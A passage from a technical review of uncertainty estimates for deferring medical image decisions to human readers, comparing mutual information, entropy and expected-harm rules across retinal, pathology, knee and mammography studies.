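| 3 (severe and proliferative) | 63% | 22% | 85% |

The figures are the percentages of test images that pass. Under dropout, the pass rate falls steeply as severity increases. This may be because most forward passes give severe disease almost no probability while a few give it much more. All 30 forward passes start from the same visual features, so a lesion missing from those features is missing from every forward pass.

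The ensemble's 85% pass rate is less reassuring than it looks, because under Toure and Stephens's formulas the skewness ratio cannot exceed 0.8 with five samples. This limit holds even if one network gives severe disease a high probability and the other four give it none. With 30 samples, the ratio can reach about 9. The dropout model's median of 1.125 for the top grade would be impossible in the ensemble, so part of the difference in pass rates comes from the number of samples.

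Ensemble size also affects MI. With S members, disagreement is on average about (S − 1)/S of what it would be with unlimited members, which is 80% for five and 97% for 30. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply their estimates by S/(S − 1). Without that correction, the deferral threshold would need to change with the number of networks.

Training settings can have larger effects. De Jong and colleagues varied the fraction of units that dropout switches off in a ResNet-18 from 0.1 to 0.9. The aleatoric and epistemic parts separated best at 0.6, but accuracy fell above about 0.5. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that training each ensemble member on a different random resample of the data increases disagreement, and that batch size, learning rate and initialisation also affect it. Developers usually choose these settings for accuracy. Too much regularisation, which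 keeps a network simple, tends to make the aleatoric part too high and the epistemic part too low.

Heiss and colleagues correct the balance between the estimates of ignorance and ambiguity after training. They fit two constants on validation data, one that makes every network more or less confident and one that stretches or shrinks the differences between networks. On text classification, this lowered the average logarithmic penalty by up to 15% compared with existing corrections. It might help a retinal grader whose networks disagree too little, but stretching cannot create disagreement where the networks agree exactly. Constants that improve the average prediction also do not guarantee that each estimate responds only to its own source.

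### Do larger models disagree less?

Networks that share part of their training have less opportunity to diverge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared their training up to different points, and found that disagreement shrank predictably as the shared portion grew. This is a concern for Toure and Stephens's retinal ensemble, whose five members start from one backbone, and for any ensemble of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network.

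Larger models also disagree less. Across several families of language models, disagreement fell in inverse proportion to a small power of the number of parameters, with exponents from 0.08 to 0.20, so a model ten times as large would show 17% to 37% less. The members' shared errors fell faster, by roughly a third to a half, so disagreement made up a growing fraction of the remaining reducible error. If image networks behave similarly, a larger grader's low MI would partly reflect real improvement, but a threshold chosen for a smaller grader would flag too few images.

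*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes how disagreement can disappear without any gain in knowledge. If each member of an ensemble averages many models, the members become more alike as that number grows, and MI approaches zero. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees. If the trees are independent draws, the variance between forests of 100 trees is a hundredth of the variance between single trees. Large neural networks might behave like such averages internally. If so, they could agree about an image that smaller networks would disagree about.

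### Human disagreement as a check

If several specialists grade the same photograph, we can check the aleatoric estimate against their disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues did this with ImageNet images that several people had labelled. For almost all methods, the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. Even a perfect method would score below 1 because many images have tied scores, but these correlations still leave much of the human disagreement unexplained.

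Two medical studies also found higher entropy where experts disagreed. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), the average entropy of a model's predictions rose with the number of pathologists who dissented from the majority. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) found higher entropy at the pixels where experts outlined a structure differently. These results do not show that the decomposition separates ignorance from ambiguity, because ignorance could raise entropy in the same places. A stronger test would also measure whether MI stays flat as expert disagreement grows.

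Even that test would have a weakness, because people may disagree about an image that is hard to read but not truly ambiguous. One specialist may notice a faint haemorrhage that another overlooks. The haemorrhage is still visible in the photograph, and a better-trained network could learn to find it. De Jong and colleagues excluded human disagreement from their error measure for this reason.

The number of graders matters too. Suppose that 80% of specialists would call an eye moderate and 20% would call it mild. Three specialists chosen at random would all agree 52% of the time, so about half of such eyes would look unambiguous in a study with three graders. Most photographs in the retinal collections used in the deferral experiment have only one grade, which rules out the check.

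Human disagreement also differs from the noise in the experiments above. Schmid, Ospel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Performance Metrics* that the chance of a doubtful label in medicine depends on the image, whereas researchers often corrupt labels uniformly. In grading, doubtful labels cluster near the borders between grades. A network that keeps MI steady under uniform noise may not do so when the noise is concentrated on the eyes that are already hardest for it to grade.

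Schmid and colleagues studied a four-grade scale of white-matter damage on brain MRI scans from 424 people, with one radiologist's grades as the reference. They computed MI from 100 dropout passes and located each scan on a map of the network's features. Four errors had low MI and lay well inside a region of scans with a different grade. A second radiologist reviewed these four and found confident "errors" in which the original grade was doubtful. Four scans are too few to estimate how common this is, but specialists could, with little effort, regrade the retinal network's most confident critical misses to learn how many are missed disease and how many are wrong labels.

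## Should a flag rest on disagreement, total uncertainty or expected harm?

A service needs to separate ignorance from ambiguity only if its flag treats them differently. It could instead flag images by total uncertainty, which combines the two, or estimate the harm each automatic decision would do and compare it with the cost of a human reading.

### Three reasons to call a human

The argument for flagging on disagreement is that a human reader helps only by knowing something the model does not. If a photograph is so blurred that anyone would be guessing, a specialist may do no better than the network. MI is instead meant to find eyes on which the model samples conflict because the training data contained few like them, and a specialist who has seen hundreds of such eyes can probably grade them correctly.

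The case for total uncertainty is that a wrong grade harms the patient whatever caused it. Band and colleagues chose total uncertainty for their retinal benchmark for this reason, arguing that an ideal score would correlate perfectly with the model's errors, and that both ignorance and ambiguity cause errors. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone forced to decide.

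The case for expected harm is that some errors do more harm than others, and neither disagreement nor total uncertainty takes this into account. A flag based on expected harm combines the probability of each grade with the harm that would result from getting it wrong.

### Calculating expected harm

Let L(a, k) be the cost of the automatic decision a when the true grade is k. If μ_k is the average probability of grade k across the model samples, the expected cost of the decision is

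R(a) = Σ_k μ_k L(a, k)

The program computes R(a) for every possible label and finds the lowest. If a human reading costs c and always gives the right grade, the program should defer the image when

min_a R(a) > c

The table below gives invented harm values in units of one human reading, so c = 1. Labels 0 and 1 have the same values because they lead to the same appointment.

| Automatic decision | True grade 0 | True grade 1 | True grade 2 | True grade 3 |
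|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Label 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Label 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Label 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Image A's samples are split between no disease and mild disease, and its average probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05). Labelling it healthy has an expected harm of 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.80. Image B's samples are split between no disease and severe disease, and its average probabilities are (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45), so labelling it healthy has an expected harm of 0.05 × 4 + 0.45 × 12 = 5.60.

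| Decision | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Label 0 or 1 | 0.80 | 5.60 |
| Label 2 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Label 3 | 2.75 | 1.55 |
| Human reading | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program keeps image A and labels it safe because that label has a lower loss than a reading. It defers image B because every label has a loss of at least 1.55, which is higher than the loss of a reading. MI and entropy are the same for both images, so neither score could distinguish them.

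Weighting errors by their harm also changes which label the program assigns. If no reader were available, the program would refer image B urgently, although grade 0 is as probable as grade 3. An ordinary classifier, which picks the most probable grade, could call the eye healthy, which carries more than three times the expected harm of an urgent referral.

The rule also gives the rare-grade example more weight than MI does. The average probabilities for that eye are (0.92, 0.01, 0.01, 0.06). Labelling it healthy has an expected harm of 0.76, almost as much as for image A, though its MI is only a twelfth of image A's.

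With only two categories, safe and critical, the rule reduces to a range of probabilities. Let q be the probability that the eye is critical, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The program defers the image if

c/M < q < 1 − c/F

If a miss counts as much as 100 readings and a false alarm as much as 3, the expected-harm rule sends an eye to a reader when its chance of being critical is between 1% and 67%. An eye with a 2% chance goes to a reader and one with a 98% chance is referred automatically, whereas entropy gives both the same priority.

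If no reader is available, the program should label an eye critical when q is at least F/(F + M). *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives this threshold for osteoarthritis. It weights a miss twice as heavily as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third instead of the usual one half.

### Where do the costs come from?

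The idea of weighing an automatic decision against the cost of a rejection goes back to C. K. Chow. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) describes later extensions to unequal error costs. It also reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener found such models unsuitable because the cost of rejection is often hard to quantify, and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead.

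A service with a fixed number of readings can avoid part of this problem. If the reader is equally accurate on every image, c is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their order, so the program can defer the images with the highest min_a R(a). It still needs the relative costs of the errors, which affect the choice of images to defer. If missing severe disease cost 20 readings instead of 12, labelling image A healthy would have an expected cost of 1.20, and a program that could defer any number of images would defer image A too.

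Even without a table of harms, flagging images by 1 minus the highest average probability assumes that every error is equally harmful, because min_a R(a) is proportional to this score when all harms are equal. Band and colleagues' benchmark has only two categories, so entropy ranks images in the same order as this score. Their flag therefore treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally harmful.

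*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve given their beliefs. This gives variance when the loss is squared error and entropy when the loss is logarithmic, but a service with its own loss table can use that instead.

### Why disagreement drops out of the calculation

An expected cost can be calculated for each model sample and then averaged, or calculated once from the average prediction. The answer is the same:

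(1/S) Σ_s Σ_k p_k^(s) L(a, k) = Σ_k μ_k L(a, k)

Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) derive the corresponding identity for a Bayesian network in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. It means that if two images have the same average prediction, any given label has the same expected harm for both, however much the sampled predictions for each image disagree.

For example, the eye with shared ambiguity has the same average prediction as image B, so each label carries the same expected harm for both, although the first eye's MI is zero. If the averages are right, the two eyes are equally likely to be severely diseased. They then have the same best automatic label and would benefit equally from an accurate human reading, so MI adds nothing to the decision.

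This argument holds only if the averaged probabilities are right, the program makes the decision only once, and the reader is equally reliable on images with the same average. Each condition can fail, and disagreement may then be useful.

### When disagreement can still help

Suppose a reader can tell which half of the samples is right about image B, but is otherwise as unsure as those samples. If the first half is right, the cheapest label is "healthy", with an expected cost of 1.40. If the second half is right, it is "severe", at 0.50. The average is 0.95, compared with 1.55 without the reader, so the reader's knowledge is worth 0.60. In general, it is worth

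min_a R(a) − (1/S) Σ_s min_a R_s(a)

where R_s(a) is the expected cost according to sample s alone. This is a measure of disagreement that uses the cost table. It is zero for image A, because either half would lead to the same decision, and zero for the shared ambiguity. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the cost table, the formula gives MI.

With such a reader, the program should refer the patient directly instead of deferring image B, because the reading costs 1 and saves only 0.60. A reader who always found the true grade would save 1.55. The argument for flagging on disagreement is therefore strongest if specialists grade well where the networks conflict and poorly where every network is unsure. That is plausible for blurred photographs, but specialists and networks may also struggle with the same borderline eyes. Testing this would require several specialists to grade the same images.

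The averaged probabilities may also be wrong. A Bayesian network only approximates the distribution over weights that its training data support, and Cobb and colleagues point out that the approximation may be poor where errors are most harmful. Morais and Pillow (2022) show in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* that unequal penalties for misses and false alarms can greatly change which information an approximation should preserve.

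Cobb and colleagues' remedy is to include the costs in training. They illustrate it with simulated blood tests and three diagnoses, where calling a severely ill patient healthy costs £100 and calling a healthy patient severely ill costs £45. All three networks they compared avoided diagnosing ill patients as healthy once the program applied the costs to their predictions. The network trained with the costs did best overall. Giving some categories more weight in the ordinary training loss, a common shortcut, did worse than standard training because the network overfitted wrong labels.

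Most of the benefit may come from weighting errors by severity after training. In Cobb and colleagues' experiment on street scenes, where recognising pedestrians and cars mattered most, choosing labels by expected utility raised a standard network's score from 0.619 to 0.676. Its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.1%, as expected when some errors matter more than others. Accounting for severity during training as well raised the score only slightly more, to 0.685.

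Disagreement could be a sign that an average is unreliable. In the rare-grade example, half the samples give the label "healthy" an expected harm of 0.16 and half give it 1.36. The average of 0.76 is too low to justify a reading, but a cautious service might still defer the image because half the samples would justify one. To test whether this caution helps, a researcher could group images with similar expected harm and check whether, within each group, those with higher MI contain more misses than their probabilities predict.

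Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether it can be trusted, and that external evaluation is essential. The cost rule also misses unanimous errors, giving image C an expected cost of only 0.16.

Disagreement is most clearly useful when the decision is repeated, because each deferred image comes back with a human grade that the developer can add to the training data. MI was designed for choosing training data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing data by MI produced better models than choosing it by total entropy.

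In simple models where Bickford Smith and colleagues could calculate the answer, MI was often a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run. It was a better estimate of how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more when choosing which image to label next. A service could therefore use expected harm to decide which patients need a reader today and MI to choose extra images for the next round of training.

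### How do the scores compare in practice?

Recent medical comparisons mostly favour total uncertainty over disagreement alone. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that looks for 24 diseases in retinal photographs. A decision counted as unsafe if the network missed any disease or was wrong about whether the eye was normal, and 229 of the 640 test decisions were unsafe. Entropy detected these with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.633 for MI from 20 random passes.

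A model that learned to combine several uncertainty measures, including MI, reached 0.747. Together, the measures therefore contain information that entropy lacks, but the model also used the network's probabilities and margins, so the improvement may not come from MI.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) used five networks to classify 5,000 ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Images with high uncertainty or an intermediate probability went to a radiologist, and the rest received an automatic recommendation for or against a biopsy. The area under the generalised risk curve, where lower is better, was 0.030 for MI, 0.026 for variance and 0.023 for 1 minus the highest probability.

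The number of cancers wrongly cleared followed the same order. With MI, the system advised against a biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant images, compared with about eight for variance and five for maximum probability. The radiologist's share of the images was similar for all three measures, between 30% and 32%. These counts are small enough to differ by chance, and their confidence intervals overlap, but MI was clearly worse at ranking errors overall.

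*Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) compared total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on 170 cysts from seven centres. Pathologists had graded each cyst as low or high risk for cancer. The classifier combined a neural network, run 30 times with dropout, with 47 decision trees based on measurements of the cyst's texture and shape. Total uncertainty gave the most consistent trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Epistemic uncertainty identified the most reliable predictions well but became unstable as the model kept more cases, and aleatoric uncertainty was the most variable.

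Aktas and colleagues also tried weighting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty unequally. At 50% coverage, the best mixture was 45% aleatoric and 55% epistemic. Its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 77.3% for equal weights, a difference of about one patient among the 85 cases kept. At 70% coverage, a mixture with 60% aleatoric uncertainty reached 73.0% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that deferring 30% to 40% of cases raises accuracy to about 80% to 85%.

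The study is weak evidence about dangerous errors. The classifier was right on 67% of the cysts, but a program that called every cyst low risk would have scored 63%. The classifier recognised only 27 of the 63 high-risk cysts. Accuracy on the unflagged cases can rise because more of them are easy low-risk cysts, so it doesn't show how many high-risk ones the flag caught.

In the retinal deferral experiment, MI left slightly fewer misses than entropy on the Bayesian network, but entropy left fewer under dropout. None of the ten scores that Toure and Stephens compared was an expected cost. They also assigned each image its most probable grade, so some of the 655 critical misses may have had a substantial probability of being critical. Choosing grades with a cost table instead would refer some of these patients without using any of the reader's time, but it would also cause more false alarms.

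### A test with a cost-based rule

No published study appears to have directly compared a cost-based deferral rule with other rules on graded medical images. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* uses unequal costs to train and evaluate models that grade retinal images, but for choosing labels rather than deferring cases.

The closest comparison is in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which used weather and river flow to predict days when the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The paper treated a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as three. It compared Chow's rule, which uses the classifier's own confidence, with a separate model that estimated the chance of error from six groups of signals, including disagreement within an ensemble.

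| Policy | Mean cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|
| Automatic, ordinary threshold (calculated) | 2.6 |
| Automatic, threshold adjusted for costs | 0.596 |
| Deferral by the six-signal error model | 0.567 |
| Deferral by Chow's rule | 0.416 |

The six-signal model ranked errors slightly better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but its decisions incurred a higher penalty. When misses are penalised so heavily, the program has to detect a 1% chance of error, and 1,195 training examples were too few to estimate such a small probability reliably. The model sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. Removing any one group of signals, including disagreement, changed the penalty by at most 0.011.

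Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with 12 other classifiers. The six-signal model beat Chow's rule on six of them, and so did a simpler method that only recalibrated the classifier's confidence. The average costs of the two methods were too close to show which was better. This suggests that a service should first check that its probabilities are accurate, and add disagreement only if that lowers the cost on validation data.

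The table also shows that adjusting the threshold alone cut the cost by more than three quarters, so most of the reduction did not require a reviewer. It is uncertain how far this applies to retinal photographs, because river temperature is a much simpler problem and the reviewers were simulated and, in this comparison, made no mistakes.

### Allowing for the reader's mistakes

Real readers also make mistakes, and these add to the cost of deferral. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) defines this cost as the price of the review plus the reader's error rate multiplied by the cost of the error. For several grades, let e_jk be the probability that the reader assigns grade j to an eye of grade k. The program should then defer when

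min_a R(a) > c + Σ_k μ_k Σ_j e_jk L(j, k)

Suppose a reader labels 10% of moderate and severe eyes as healthy and makes no other mistakes. The expected harm of deferring image B is then 1 + 0.1 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.45 × 12) = 1.56. That is slightly more than the 1.55 for urgent referral, so the program should refer the patient directly instead of sending the image to a reader.

Yu and colleagues show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the deferred cases. In their test, the model was right on 93% of the deferred days, so a simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. A reviewer could improve on the Bayesian retinal network with much lower accuracy, because the network correctly grades only about 62% of the images that MI defers at 80% coverage. A specialist should be able to do better.

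*Learning to defer* estimates the human reader's errors from data. Developers usually train the classifier together with a second component, the rejector, on cases for which they have both the true answer and a human's decision. The rejector learns where the human does better than the model. It can therefore leave an image to the model when the model is uncertain but humans also find the image hard, or defer an image when the model is fairly confident but humans rarely get that type wrong. This directly addresses the main argument for using disagreement, because the rejector learns where a human has useful knowledge instead of inferring it from conflict between networks.

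Sulman and colleagues cite one such system, CoDoC, which improved the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Yu and colleagues describe other versions that handle several experts, limits on their workload and missing human decisions.

The method did poorly in the river test, where two versions had losses of 1.048 and 1.310 per day, higher than those of the automatic program with an adjusted threshold. However, these versions were restricted. They left the classifier unchanged and learned from 707 simulated decisions by a reader who was right 90% of the time on every kind of case, so the rejector could not learn which kinds of case the reader was better at.

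A retinal service would need records of its own readers' grades alongside a more reliable reference, such as a panel's grade. The public collections cannot supply these because they mostly have one grade per photograph. Eyes with severe disease are also rare. A reader who misses 5% of them would miss only about ten in 200, too few to learn which features of an eye make the reader overlook disease.

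## What do other grading tasks and clinical studies show?

The evidence for per-class scores comes from one experiment on public collections of retinal photographs. None of the studies below tests such a score on another task, but they show how well simpler flags catch dangerous errors elsewhere and how doctors respond to a screening program's advice in routine care.

### Retinal photographs from a Finnish hospital district

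Public collections can differ from the images taken in everyday hospital care. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022), Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues therefore used photographs from routine care in Central Finland. They trained nine Bayesian methods and one ordinary network on 39,482 images, tested them on 11,285 others, and deferred the images whose average prediction had the highest entropy.

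Deferring 30% of the images raised the AUROC for seven of the ten networks when the task was to decide whether an eye needs referral. On the full five-grade scale, the same deferral lowered quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the reference grades, for nine of the ten. With Monte Carlo dropout, kappa fell from 0.803 to 0.753 at 30% deferral and to 0.721 at 50%. Jaskari and colleagues call this failure on clinical data extremely concerning.

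A falling kappa does not always mean that the flag has failed, however. Kappa is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If a flag defers most of the diseased eyes, the chance figure for the remaining eyes shrinks, and kappa can fall while the program makes fewer mistakes. In this invented example, all eyes are either healthy or moderately diseased:

| | Healthy eyes | False alarms | Diseased eyes | Misses | Error rate | Kappa |
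|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deferral | 800 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 6.0% | 0.81 |
| After deferring 300 | 650 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 3.6% | 0.69 |

The flag has referred half of the missed cases to a reader, yet kappa is lower. The same may have happened in Finland, but the published results include kappa and AUROC, not a breakdown of errors by severity.

Jaskari and colleagues' remedy was a new score, QWK-Risk, built from kappa itself:

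QWK-Risk = −Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j κ(C + S_ji)

Here μ_i is the average probability of grade i, and C is a table of predicted against true grades for the validation images. S_ji adds an image with label j and true grade i to the table, and κ is the kappa of the enlarged table. The score is high when adding the new image is expected to lower kappa. Deferring 30% of the images by this score raised kappa for all ten networks, to between 0.859 and 0.884.

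QWK-Risk resembles the expected-harm rule but uses an agreement statistic instead of a table of harms, and the two can defer different patients. Most eyes are healthy, so a correct label of "proliferative" raises kappa much more than a correct label of "healthy". QWK-Risk therefore tends to defer eyes that the network confidently labels healthy before those it confidently labels severe. Part of the gain in kappa comes from this choice of which eyes to defer, and it is unclear whether more of the disease that the network missed reached a human reader.

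The worst cases are also rare in the Finnish screening data. The test set has 177 severe and 24 proliferative images, together 1.8% of the total, compared with 4.6% in the EyePACS test set. Jaskari and colleagues suggest that frequent screening is one reason, because doctors refer and treat patients before the disease becomes advanced. With only 24 proliferative images, one more miss raises the miss rate for that grade by about four percentage points.

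### Prostate biopsies

Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 on the International Society of Urological Pathology scale. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) counted errors separately for each grade, which few studies of uncertainty do.

Their flag uses conformal prediction, rather than disagreement, to turn a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The program checks how well each label fits the new image, compares this with how well the correct labels fitted a set of calibration images (here 837 biopsies), and drops any label whose fit is unusually poor. The developer chooses a confidence level. At 99.9%, the set should leave out the true label for about one biopsy in 1,000, if new biopsies resemble the calibration ones. The program reports the label if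 only one remains, and a pathologist decides if several or none remain.

On 794 stored biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, the classifier alone missed 10 of 354 cancers and called 4 of 440 benign samples cancerous. With the flag set to 99.9% confidence, 175 biopsies (22%) went to a pathologist, and the classifier missed one cancer among the rest. Sending a random 22% would have caught about two of the ten. Ten misses is a small sample, but the result is good evidence that a flag can catch most missed cancers when the classifier is already accurate.

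Such errors are easy to overlook in a smaller test. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a grading program found all 109 malignant slides in an external set of 150. A program that missed 2.7% of cancers, close to the 2.8% that Olsson and colleagues' classifier missed, would still have a 5% chance of finding all 109.

Grading the cancers was much harder than finding them. The next table gives the results at 80% confidence.

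| True grade | Biopsies | Classifier alone: wrong grade | Flag: true grade left out | Flag: sent to a pathologist | Flag: one label, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 15% | 16% | 27% | 56% |
| 2 | 62 | 53% | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | 31 | 61% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| 4 | 41 | 51% | 17% | 68% | 15% |
| 5 | 48 | 38% | 10% | 52% | 38% |

Among the 89 biopsies of grade 4 or 5, the flag reduced errors from 39 to 12, mainly by sending most of these biopsies to a pathologist. The program graded only 24 correctly without help. The table also counts a grade 5 cancer graded as 4 the same as one graded as 1, although the second error could be much worse for the patient.

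A badly chosen confidence level can add errors. Olsson and colleagues also tried 67%, because earlier work had defined a consensus as agreement among two thirds of expert pathologists. Errors on grade 1 rose from 26 to 49, since that level allows more mistakes than the classifier was making on this common grade. When they required 85% confidence for grade 1 and 67% for the others, total errors fell from 117 to 70. A service could also set a level for each grade, without measuring disagreement, to require more confidence before it rules out a critical grade.

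In a further test on 179 biopsies with rare cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer, the flag reduced errors in detecting cancer from 44 to 3, but it sent 80% of the biopsies to a pathologist. It correctly identified most of this tissue as unfamiliar. Sending a random 80% would have left about nine errors, so most of the reduction came from the number of biopsies sent, and a smaller part came from the flag's ability to pick out the errors.

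More recent pathology work can compute epistemic uncertainty but often defers by something else. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, combined five large networks that other groups had pretrained on tissue images. Each has its own final classifier, and training rewards the five classifiers for matching one another as well as the correct labels. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that

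MI ≤ ((K − 1) / K²) × L

where K is the number of networks and L is the total penalty for mismatched predictions. With five networks, MI can be at most 0.16 times the penalty, so training that lowers the penalty also forces MI down.

Training the networks to agree is a problem for using MI as a flag, because low disagreement on a new slide is then weaker evidence that their prediction is correct. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates. They use total entropy, rather than MI, to choose which slides to defer. On a public set of prostate biopsies with six categories, entropy separated wrong from correct predictions with an effect size equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.83. The overall error rate among the kept slides fell steadily as more were deferred, but that rate does not single out missed high-grade cancers.

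*nnMIL* (2025), another pathology system, obtains several predictions from different parts of a slide's features. It calculates both MI and average entropy, the aleatoric part, but for simplicity uses only average entropy to score whole slides. Slides with confident but contradictory predictions would therefore get a low uncertainty score.

### Knee X-rays and bowel images

Radiologists usually diagnose knee osteoarthritis from grade 2 upwards. *The value of deep learning-based X-ray techniques*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled results from 30 models on 11,057 knees whose true grade was 2. The models labelled about 7% of them grade 0 and 10% grade 1, so roughly one knee in six fell below the diagnostic threshold. Most of these errors were only one grade off. A score that gives extra weight to errors between distant grades would penalise them less than rarer confusions between the lowest and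 highest grades, even though they result in a missed diagnosis.

Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, treat the knee grade as a continuous number and estimate its uncertainty in a single pass. Their network outputs a predicted grade γ and three positive numbers, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the grade's possible mean and variance. Under that distribution, the variance of the mean, the usual epistemic score for this type of network, is

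β / (ν(α − 1))

This gives one number for each knee and does not show which grades are in doubt. Uncertainty was higher on average for misgraded knees, and accuracy rose steadily as Li and Zhou deferred the most uncertain ones. They also estimated the average cost per patient, including clinicians' time and penalties for missed arthritis and needless referrals, and found it lowest at an intermediate referral rate. They used these penalties only to evaluate the flag, since epistemic uncertainty alone decides which knees a clinician sees. The study is weak evidence because its description of the experiments has a placeholder where the dataset's name should be, and Li and Zhou did not test the network at an outside hospital.

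*AGE-Net* (2026) classes a knee as doubtful when the prediction is uncertain and the predicted grade is also close to a boundary between grades. Like the plain sum over thresholds, it treats all four boundaries alike, although the one between grades 1 and 2 decides the diagnosis.

In ulcerative colitis, doctors score inflammation of the bowel lining from 0 to 3 on the Mayo endoscopic scale. The published AI results are mostly accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Inflammatory Bowel Disease Endoscopy*, a review, describes one algorithm that distinguished scores 1, 2 and 3 with 77.2% accuracy, and a combined system that separated 0 from 1 with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for trainee endoscopists. Separating 0 from 1 matters because patients with a score of 1 relapse more often, even though both scores count as healed.

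In *Deep Learning Model for Mayo Score Classification from Colonoscopy Images*, Dağcı, Yağlı and colleagues calculated the quantity that a boundary score needs, the combined probability of the grades with active disease (scores 2 and 3). They used 4,000 images from about 150 patients at one centre. For each examination, they averaged the probability of each of these two scores, added the averages, and compared the sum with a blood marker of inflammation and a tissue score. If they ran the network several times with dropout, the spread of that combined probability would give the boundary MI. They evaluated the model by accuracy, related measures and its confusion matrix.

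### Mammograms that AI reads alone

Breast screening has a much larger test of deferral, although the task is binary and the program estimates the probability of cancer instead of assigning a grade. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a study described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues let AI decide alone when it was confident and left the other examinations to the two radiologists. The software was a ScreenPoint Medical model, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

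Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. They set the thresholds on half the data and tested the strategy on the other half. According to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025), they compared eight uncertainty measures. They chose the entropy of the average cancer probability in the most suspicious region.

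With two possible outcomes, this score depends only on how close the average probability is to 50%. For example, three cancers that the AI would not have recalled had probability scores of 30, 40 and 44 out of 100, and uncertainties of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. The strategy therefore resembles setting two probability cutoffs and having radiologists read the examinations that fall between them.

AI alone read 38% of the examinations. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. In the examinations where the AI was confident, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists, a difference of about three of the roughly 77 cancers in the group. However, RSNA shows only one cancer found at screening that the strategy would have missed. This was the one with a score of 30, an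 early cancer confined to the milk ducts in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also judged that breast normal, and only the second reading led to her recall.

The published rates do not show whether the uncertainty score was necessary. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tested a simpler rule on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI system had scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as negative and having radiologists read the rest would have halved the reading. The share of women with a cancer found at screening would have fallen from 0.61% to 0.60%, or about 12 fewer women. The loss per examination is similar to that in the Dutch study, but the two studies included different women and used different reading rules, so comparing them does not show which kind of score is better.

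Verboom and colleagues, quoted in AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications*, suggest a refinement in which AI alone would read only the examinations with a low probability of cancer and high certainty. Radiologists would then check every woman the AI flagged for recall. This would reduce false alarms and might reassure the many women who want a radiologist to read their mammogram. It would not catch cancers that the AI confidently misses, because the AI would still read those examinations alone.

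The workload figures may not apply in other countries either. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that they would probably differ in the United States, where a single radiologist reads most mammograms.

### Which of these tests isolate disagreement?

| Study | Task and test data | Score | Sent to a human | Effect on dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaskari and colleagues | Five retinal grades, 11,285 images | Entropy or QWK-Risk | 30% or 50% | Reported as kappa |
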